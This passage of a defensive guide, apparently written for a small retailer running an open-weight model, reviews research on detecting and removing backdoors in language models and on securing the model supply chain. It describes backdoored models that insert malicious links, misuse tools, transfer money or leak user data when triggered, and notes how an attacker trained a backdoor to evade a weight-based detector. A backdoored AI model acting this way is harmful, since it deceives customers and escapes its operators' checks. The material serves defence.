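| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
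| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It needs no extra training and does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger can sometimes set off a backdoor too.

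These are the best published results for a method that starts without the trigger, but they come from a small test. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Even a low rate could make most warnings false, as with the scanners for malicious files. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about 11 of every 12 warnings would be wrong.

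The scanner might also miss the retailer's kind of backdoor. To detect fixed outputs, its last step measures how similar the replies to different prompts become. If a model answers each question properly and then adds a link, its replies would probably not become similar enough to be flagged, so the retailer would need a different measure, such as a count of new links. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

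Searches that don't start from leaked text have done worse. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) planted backdoors triggered by a pair of opening and closing tokens, then scored 192 candidate pairs on each model. The true pair always ranked first. But when the study left it out and had software search step by step for a better pair, the software never found the trigger, because most wrong guesses scored about the same and gave the search no direction. This scoring method can therefore confirm a suspected trigger but is poor at discovering one.

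### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone running an open model can record them and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. These probes had a more than 99% chance of rating a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Some of them learned from general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't include the trigger.

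A probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a live system than for checking a model before launch. It can also miss the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify language still classified the triggered input as English through the middle and later layers, because the model carried the signal in a form they didn't measure.

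Researchers can also look for individual internal features that respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this for the same family of language-switching models, and turning off selected features suppressed the backdoor. But the researchers knew the trigger from the start, so it remains unclear whether a retailer could find an unknown trigger this way.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

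If the engineers have the original model, they can subtract its weights from the suspect's and study the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning changes some tokens' scores a great deal too, so Khilar compares each score with those from at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same model:

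z = (score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

The token with the highest z is suspected of being part of the trigger. In one example, the trigger was the nonsense phrase "Quartz ledger", and "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method never runs the model, which is an advantage if the model's files may be dangerous.

Khilar fixed the rules in writing, then built new backdoors to test them on. The method named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and an adjusted version flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then added a penalty for high z scores to the training. The method found none of the resulting triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who has read the paper could do the same.

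Size is another problem, because Khilar's models had well under a billion parameters and the retailer's has 7 billion. Khilar cites a study of a related method, which classifies adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights. The method's score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The retailer's copy is also quantized, which would make the comparison harder still because quantization changes nearly every weight slightly.

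Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of weights. They take a clean model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. This teaches it the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, as long as none of the prompts touch on the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and score each prompt x by the gap between them, added up over the layers l:

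s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Prompts related to the trigger should have the largest gaps, even if they don't contain it. One test model responded with a Voldemort quote when a user gushed about Harry Potter, and other prompts about the books also scored highly. The method ranked related prompts well above chance on backdoors that the researchers planted and on several made by others, across models from different families. The clean model doesn't have to be the exact original of the suspect model, which helps when an uploader hasn't named the original.

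The method produces a ranking that somebody has to read, not a yes-or-no verdict. An AI model wrote the 518 groups of test prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers did ask for a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. This makes the test easier than a real search. The method could also fail if the trigger is common. For example, if the 10,000 ordinary prompts included questions about deliveries, the clean model would learn the backdoored response to them and the gap would disappear.

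There may be no general test for hidden backdoors. According to Khilar, cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain simple networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Most real attackers would instead use poisoned examples to train a backdoor into the model, and another researcher argues that backdoors made this way can always be reconstructed from the weights. Neither argument shows what the retailer can find in a full-sized chat model.

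### Watching what the model does in use

Monitoring requires only the messages and replies, not the weights, so customers of closed models can do it too. Its big advantage is that a backdoor can't harm customers until someone uses the trigger, and the triggering message and the model's reply are then visible to whoever is monitoring.

With open weights, engineers can investigate a suspicious conversation by rerunning it on the same model as often as they like, removing parts of the text until the bad reply stops, and comparing the reply with one from the publisher's original model.

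Monitoring misses harm that doesn't show in what the engineers are watching. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that gives the user the same reply whether or not the trigger is present, but makes different hidden tool calls, so the paper's defences inspect those calls. It also cites an attack in which a triggered agent leaked users' information through what looked like ordinary document searches. Two commercial-style safety filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the attack. The retailer would need to log every tool call as well as the text of each reply.

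### How many of these tests were blind

A method can work without the trigger, but most of the evidence comes from tests by people who knew what the trigger was. These researchers could have tuned their methods, perhaps without meaning to, to detect backdoors they built.

| Method | Access needed | Who planted the backdoors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Model files | The researchers planted 45 of 47 | Found 41 of 47 and flagged 0 of 13 clean models |
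| Activation probes | Weights and contrasting examples | Researchers | Score above 99% on triggered prompts |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned versions | The researcher, after fixing the rules | Found 14 of 14, but none when the attacker trained against the method |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation comparison | Weights and a clean model | The researchers and others | Ranked related prompts well above chance |

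The closest thing to a blind test is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. Separate test teams held back a set of models, and developers submitted detectors to run on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. But for today's large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner, released weeks later, avoids part of this problem by searching only text that the model leaks.

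Probably almost none of the checks most organisations are likely to run before launch can detect a backdoor. The scanners on model hubs look for malicious files, and standard benchmarks rarely contain the trigger. Li and colleagues tested seven defences from the research literature and judged existing techniques "largely ineffective" at detecting or reducing backdoor behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its work as groundwork for a practical scanner, and recommends it only as one part of a wider defence.

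Testing can still find some backdoors. A company that ran Microsoft's method would have a good chance of catching a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed reply. Its chances would be worse against a trigger like AISLE's, which was Linux kernel code in general rather than a secret phrase the method could recover. A link filter would detect a malicious link even if every method in the table missed the backdoor that produced it.

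### Removing a backdoor by further training

If the engineers suspect a backdoor, they could try to train it out without finding the trigger. The retailer's ordinary fine-tuning may only weaken it, so researchers have tried training aimed at a different backdoor that the defender knows about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In the larger Llama model, training out a backdoor that switched the reply to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect.

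The method did poorly on backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". On the larger Llama model, these backdoors still worked almost every time after training against other kinds of backdoor. This is a concern for the retailer, because a fixed malicious link is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* has more encouraging results, including a widely quoted figure of 87%. Gabriel Huang and colleagues, mostly at ServiceNow Research, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it misuse tools, for example by transferring money or deleting files. They counted a backdoor as cleared if it then worked in at most about 5% of triggered attempts.

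| Backdoors from the attacker | What the defender did | Triggers the defender knew | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Planted a new backdoor | None of the attacker's | About 56% |
| One | Planted a new backdoor, then trained it out | None of the attacker's | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Two to four | Planted a new backdoor | None of the attacker's | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| Two to four | Planted a new backdoor, then trained it out | None of the attacker's | 19 of 21 (90%) |
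| Two to four | Trained out one of the attacker's backdoors | One of the attacker's | 52 of 60 others (87%) |

The 87% comes from the last row, where the defender already knows one of the attacker's triggers, which a retailer probably wouldn't. The row above it is the realistic case. Its result is just as good but is based on only 21 measurements.

Neither the 87% nor the 90% figure is the probability that a treated model is safe. An attacker who plants four backdoors needs only one to survive, and the surviving backdoors were concentrated among particular triggers. Training out a backdoor triggered by a network address, for instance, did the least to remove the others. All the tests used one model and one set of tasks. The researchers did not design their backdoors to resist removal, whereas Zhan and colleagues did so with the ones that survived fine-tuning. After the harmful action stopped,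 the model's internal activity still showed signs that it recognised the trigger.

The engineers also can't confirm that the treatment worked. The researchers could measure success because they knew every trigger, but someone who doesn't know the trigger would see the same normal replies before and after. Training a model against its own bad behaviour can even make the backdoor harder to detect, as it did in a 2024 Anthropic study that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite.

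More direct repairs have similar limits. Khilar restored all the weights that had revealed the trigger to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Zingg and colleagues conclude that quick fixes to a model's behaviour are not robust and that a dependable fix would probably require retraining the model. Unless the original is poisoned too, the retailer can more cheaply delete the suspect copy and start again from the publisher's weights.

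## What a security review checks and which attacks it stops

Starting again from the publisher's weights helps only if the retailer knows which copy it has been running and can verify that the new one is genuine. A security review should therefore check both first, then the training data, the server and the model's replies. More than a third of organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey had no process for such a review, although engineers without AI expertise can do most of the steps.

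| Step | What the engineers should have at the end | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | A list of models with versions and file hashes, and a named person for each | With every new or changed model |
| Source and signature | The publisher's files at a fixed version, with a verified signature or a note that there is none | With every download |
| Isolated loading | A record that the files loaded without custom code or attempts to connect out | With every download |
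| Template and code comparison | A chat template that somebody has read and approved | With every download |
| Training data controls | A dated copy of the exact training set | With every round of fine-tuning |
| Behaviour tests | Results from a fixed set of questions | After any change to the model, adapter, template or system prompt |
| Server login and patching | A failed attempt to connect from outside, and a list of software versions | Monthly, and after any change to the network |
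| Access rights | A worst case and a limit for each tool | Whenever the engineers add a tool |
| Output checks | Proof that a planted bad link does not reach the chat window | After any change to the website |
| Monitoring | Logs of prompts, replies and tool calls, and somebody who reads them | Continuously |
| Withdrawal plan | A tested way to switch the assistant off | Twice a year |

### Listing the models

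The inventory should include copies left over from trials, because nobody updates them. The owner of each model needs the authority to switch it off without asking anyone.

The inventory is most useful when somebody publishes a warning, because the retailer can check in a minute whether the warning applies to it instead of searching every machine. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) began with 16,977 flagged models and found 5,040 public code repositories that referred to at least one. Some of these references are harmless. The most common is to one of Hugging Face's own test models, and the most widely reused model is YOLO11, from a family whose files Hugging Face's scanner has wrongly labelled unsafe. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an overly detailed inventory can help attackers plan, so the retailer should keep it off the servers it describes.

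### How a signature works

Cryptographic signing lets the retailer check that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. The usual format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Its signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025).

The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds:

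M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

σ = Sign(sk, M)

M is the manifest, H the hash function, sk the private key and σ the signature. The publisher ships the signature as a separate file, so OpenSSF's format works without repackaging the model.

The retailer's software makes two checks. It uses the publisher's public key pk to confirm that the signature belongs to this manifest, then hashes the downloaded files itself and compares the results with the list:

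Verify(pk, M, σ) = true

H(downloaded fileᵢ) = H(fileᵢ) for every i

Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so the second check fails. An attacker who also edits the manifest fails the first check, because nobody can sign the new manifest in the publisher's name without the private key.

Publishers can lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign without a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. After the publisher signs, the service records the signature in a public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how the user's software then checks the signature against a trusted identity.

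The retailer has to know which account should have signed a model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying the model types in that account's name. An engineer who copies the name from the download page gets no protection if an impostor wrote the page.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed those exact files. It is not evidence that the holder is honest. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and the signature would have verified. A genuine publisher whose training data was poisoned would also sign the backdoored model in good faith.

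It also matters who made the signature. Some software distribution sites sign whatever their users upload, which protects against later tampering. But a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). A signature the publisher makes with its own key before uploading protects better against a stolen token. Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The missing site record matters little to the retailer, because an identical copy from another site is the same model.

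Some signatures cover only part of the download. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the attack worked through templates and other files that the signature did not cover. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents that attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

Many companies don't check models when they load them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a system that runs models across many machines. KServe usually downloads a model from storage each time it starts a new copy, and nothing verifies the downloaded files. Verification need not slow delivery much. Hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although a separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

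The retailer can also sign its own files. Once its engineers have approved a merged model, chat template and system prompt, they can sign the whole folder with a key kept off the server and have the server verify the signature at each start. An intruder who swapped the model would then also have to disable the check.

### How many models are signed

In the most recent published count that is easy to find, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. That count covers an older method, in which uploaders sign each change to a repository, and it predates the OpenSSF signing format, so today's share could be quite different.

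A lack of rules probably explains much of the shortage of signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Maven Central, the main site for Java software, has required signatures since 2005, while Hugging Face had no stated policy. Hugging Face also did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust the "verified" label on its website. Progress has been faster in smaller, curated catalogues. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too.

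Quantized copies are even harder to verify, because the publisher signs the original weights but the retailer runs a file that somebody else made from them. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but an attacker could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. The only way to prove that the copy is faithful is to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None included enough information for someone else to repeat the conversion reliably. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none listed the computer settings used, which can change the result. Still, for four repositories with unusually good documentation, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

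An approximate match is a weak substitute for an exact one, because small, normal differences between computers can hide tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. The BadEngram attack changed only about a tenth of that share. A carefully targeted edit also got past Liu and Tsai's statistical test.

If the retailer quantizes the publisher's weights itself, it can repeat the conversion later to check for tampering. Liu and Tsai found that the same program on the same machine produced an identical file every time, so the engineers only need to record the file's hash. This check won't detect original weights designed to misbehave only after quantization, which is one reason to run the behaviour tests on the quantized copy.

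Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the file integrity of unsigned models as an open risk, according to Help Net Security. On present evidence, that would apply to most models on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that compares two models' structure, tokenizers and weights to judge whether they share an origin. The tool could expose a model whose description is false. It would be less useful against a backdoored copy, because Cisco designed it to recognise related models even after fine-tuning, so it would still match a backdoored Llama to the original.

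### From the first load to the behaviour tests

The engineers should load each model in isolation the first time and refuse any model that needs code from its publisher to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), so refusing these models excludes few overall.

Next, a reviewer reads every small file in the folder and compares the chat template with the publisher's. The engineers should save the approved template separately and have the server load that copy.

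The training data needs the controls already described, such as a random draw from the whole ticket archive, a limit on examples from each customer, and the removal of private details. Natanzi and Tang also recommend separating duties to guard against insiders. At the retailer, this could mean that whoever edits the training examples does not approve the finished model, which a company with three engineers can manage.

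Behaviour tests are the last check before launch and should use the exact combination of model, adapter, template and system prompt that customers will use. They will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but they are much better at measuring weaknesses that need no trigger, such as how readily the model follows instructions hidden in a document.

Models differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

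Extra training can narrow the gap. Alice, a company that sells safety training data, says its data raised the same Nemotron model's resistance to such attacks by 41 percentage points. Alice may have used a different test, so its figure can't be subtracted from Gray Swan's 94.3%. But both results suggest that the retailer should compare models' resistance to prompt injection before choosing one, since changing models is easiest then.

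### Checks on the running system

The simplest server test is to try reaching it from a phone that is off the company's network. If the server answers, strangers can reach it too. Somebody should also subscribe to security notices for the inference server and every program around it, and there should be a deadline for installing urgent fixes.

To check access rights, the engineers go through the assistant's tools and confirm that ordinary software enforces each limit. They check staff access the same way. A change to the system prompt or the model file should need a second person's approval and leave a record.

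Output checks can fail without anyone noticing, so the engineers should test them. They can make the model produce a link to an unapproved address and confirm that the website removes it. They should repeat the test with the address split over several lines and with a telephone number as the address.

Monitoring covers events outside the company as well as the assistant's own conversations. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants of a model, changes to the site that distributes it, new ways to misuse it and newly reported vulnerabilities. The retailer's logs will contain customers' private details, so the logs need restricted access and a deletion date.

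The withdrawal plan has to settle in advance what customers will use in place of the assistant, perhaps a contact form. Staff should save the model files and logs before deleting anything, because those are the evidence of what went wrong. If an intruder may have reached the server, staff must also replace every key stored there. The logs should allow the retailer to find and warn each customer who received a bad link. Restoring last month's version can fix a faulty fine-tune, but it won't help if both versions use the same suspect base model.

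### Where the official guidance differs

The most useful advice to enterprises in Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 paper on 30 types of risk is to "establish provenance before behavior", because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The companies also recommend controls that can be updated quickly, such as input filters and limits on how often each user can send requests, because retraining a model may take longer than attackers need. This first paper focuses on the model, and the companies plan others on the surrounding systems and applications.

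On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free suite of tools built with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it combines the paper's risk definitions with tests and with further training to correct the weaknesses they find. Gray Swan developed 12 of the suite's benchmarks with NVIDIA, and these cover the paper's five groups of risk. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the definitions in an index that tests harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. These tests measure general behaviour, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass them.

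OWASP starts from the finished application instead. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications puts prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information, supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, and careless handling of model output. The other five are excessive permissions, exposure of the system prompt, weaknesses in retrieval, misinformation, and uncontrolled use of computing power.

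The government advice that best fits the retailer is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The US National Security Agency published it in April 2024 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies, for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. The agencies advise inspecting an imported model in a separate secure zone before using it, verifying hashes and signatures, and protecting the interfaces that other software uses to reach the model. In May 2025, CISA, the NCSC and others added advice on training data, including signatures and records of origin for datasets.

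In December 2025 the NCSC warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens. The filters that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend can still help, but in the NCSC's view a good filter does not justify giving an assistant dangerous permissions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more general guidance. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The framework is more useful for deciding who is responsible than which file to inspect. NIST's playbook for the governing part refers readers to a bank regulator's handbook on model risk. NIST also publishes a technical catalogue of attacks on AI, last updated in March 2025.

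For the retailer, the guides differ most in where to begin. A company that has not yet downloaded a model should follow Microsoft and NVIDIA, because a malicious file can undermine every later step. A company whose assistant is already live should probably begin with OWASP's list, since anyone can already post a review containing hidden instructions. Much of the guidance also stops too early. Batzolis and colleagues found that frameworks from the European standards body ETSI and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA cover retiring a system, while most of the others they compared, including Google's, do not.

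None of these bodies has shown that its recommendations reduce incidents, and no published study appears to compare companies that follow them with companies that don't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which advises developers who release models, describes its ratings of different safeguards as its researchers' best guesses. The closest thing to field evidence is about ordinary logins, which protected Instagram accounts that had a second login step and nearly all the Open WebUI servers in Intruder's scan.

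### Which attacks each control would stop

The next two tables rate the controls against the main attacks. "Stops" means the control would normally prevent the attack if properly applied, "limits" means it would catch some cases or reduce the harm, and "misses" means it would make little difference. The ratings are judgments based on the experiments and incidents, as nobody has tested every control against every attack. The tables leave out the inventory and the withdrawal plan because they shorten almost any incident but don't prevent it.

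| Attack | Official source and signature | Isolated loading | Template and code comparison | Training data controls | Behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in a download | Stops | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Altered chat template | Stops | Misses | Stops | Misses | Limits |
| Backdoor in a stranger's copy or adapter | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Backdoor in the publisher's own model | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
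| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits |
| Private training data extracted through the chat | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Stranger on an open server | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Planted review or help page | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Invented web address | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |
| Insecure code from a coding model | Limits | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits |

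| Attack | Server login and patching | Access rights | Output checks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in a download | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits |
| Altered chat template | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Backdoor in a stranger's copy or adapter | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Backdoor in the publisher's own model | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
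| Private training data extracted through the chat | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits |
| Stranger on an open server | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Planted review or help page | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Invented web address | Misses | Misses | Stops | Limits |
| Insecure code from a coding model | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits |

Output checks are often rated "limits" because they remove bad links well but often miss wrong answers. An approved link list would stop the malicious link in nearly every row about the assistant's replies but let through a false returns policy. For insecure code, the output check is a security scan and human review before the code goes live.

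No control fully stops a backdoor that the original publisher put in, knowingly or not. The retailer can only limit the damage and choose a publisher with a reputation to lose.

### What the law requires

A company is probably responsible for what its assistant tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812 including interest and fees. This small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a mistake rather than an attack. But if courts elsewhere ask about reasonable care, a dated record of a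 security review would be useful evidence.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers products with digital elements, such as devices and apps. It generally doesn't cover ordinary websites, but a retailer that put its assistant into a phone app sold or supplied commercially in the EU would probably count as a manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including checks on third-party components, even free ones.

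The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Somebody who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

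C ≈ 6 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed. If the retailer trains its 7-billion-parameter model three times over 5,000 tickets of 500 tokens each, C is about 3 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 100,000 times below that threshold. The retailer would therefore not take on a model provider's duties. The Act's separate rule that people must be able to tell they are talking to an AI, which has applied since August 2026, does affect its chat window.

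The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Volunteers who supply free open-source software outside a business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects in it. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so a shopper who lost money after following a bad link would probably need another legal route.

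Data protection law may affect the retailer sooner than any of these. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, if the assistant leaks customers' details, the retailer normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator.

### What to do first, and when to pay someone else

The signing tools, template checkers and link filters are mostly free, so the main cost of a review is staff time, for which reliable figures are hard to find. A small company should start with the controls that take little time and stop entire attacks. These are using the publisher's own files at a fixed version, running no setup scripts or custom code, and doing its own quantization. The company should then let only the website connect to the inference server and check the links in the model's replies. These steps, along with naming an owner and saving the logs, would take one engineer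 perhaps a week.

The retailer should also ask whether it needs fine-tuning. A system prompt and retrieval may produce a good enough assistant, and leaving out the ticket archive removes the risk of poisoned tickets, leaked customer details and weakened refusals. Searching for hidden backdoors can wait, because the methods are immature and the cheaper controls limit much of the harm.

Cost alone may not justify running the model in-house. It saves money only if

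T × p > H + m × w

where T is the number of tokens a month in millions, p the price per million from a hosted service, H the monthly cost of hardware, m the days of upkeep and w the cost of an engineer's day. Suppose the retailer has 300 chats a day and each uses 8,000 tokens, including the retrieved documents. That is 72 million tokens a month, which would cost $216 at $3 per million. If a rented graphics card costs $500 a month and one day of upkeep another $500, the in-house assistant costs nearly five times as much. The retailer would need about 1,400 chats a day to break even. The prices are assumptions, but a cheaper hosted model would push the break-even point higher still.

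A small shop therefore needs another reason to run its own model, such as data it isn't allowed to send to an outside company. If it has nobody to take responsibility for the model, install urgent fixes within days and read the logs every week, it should choose a managed service or an outside host for an open-weight model.
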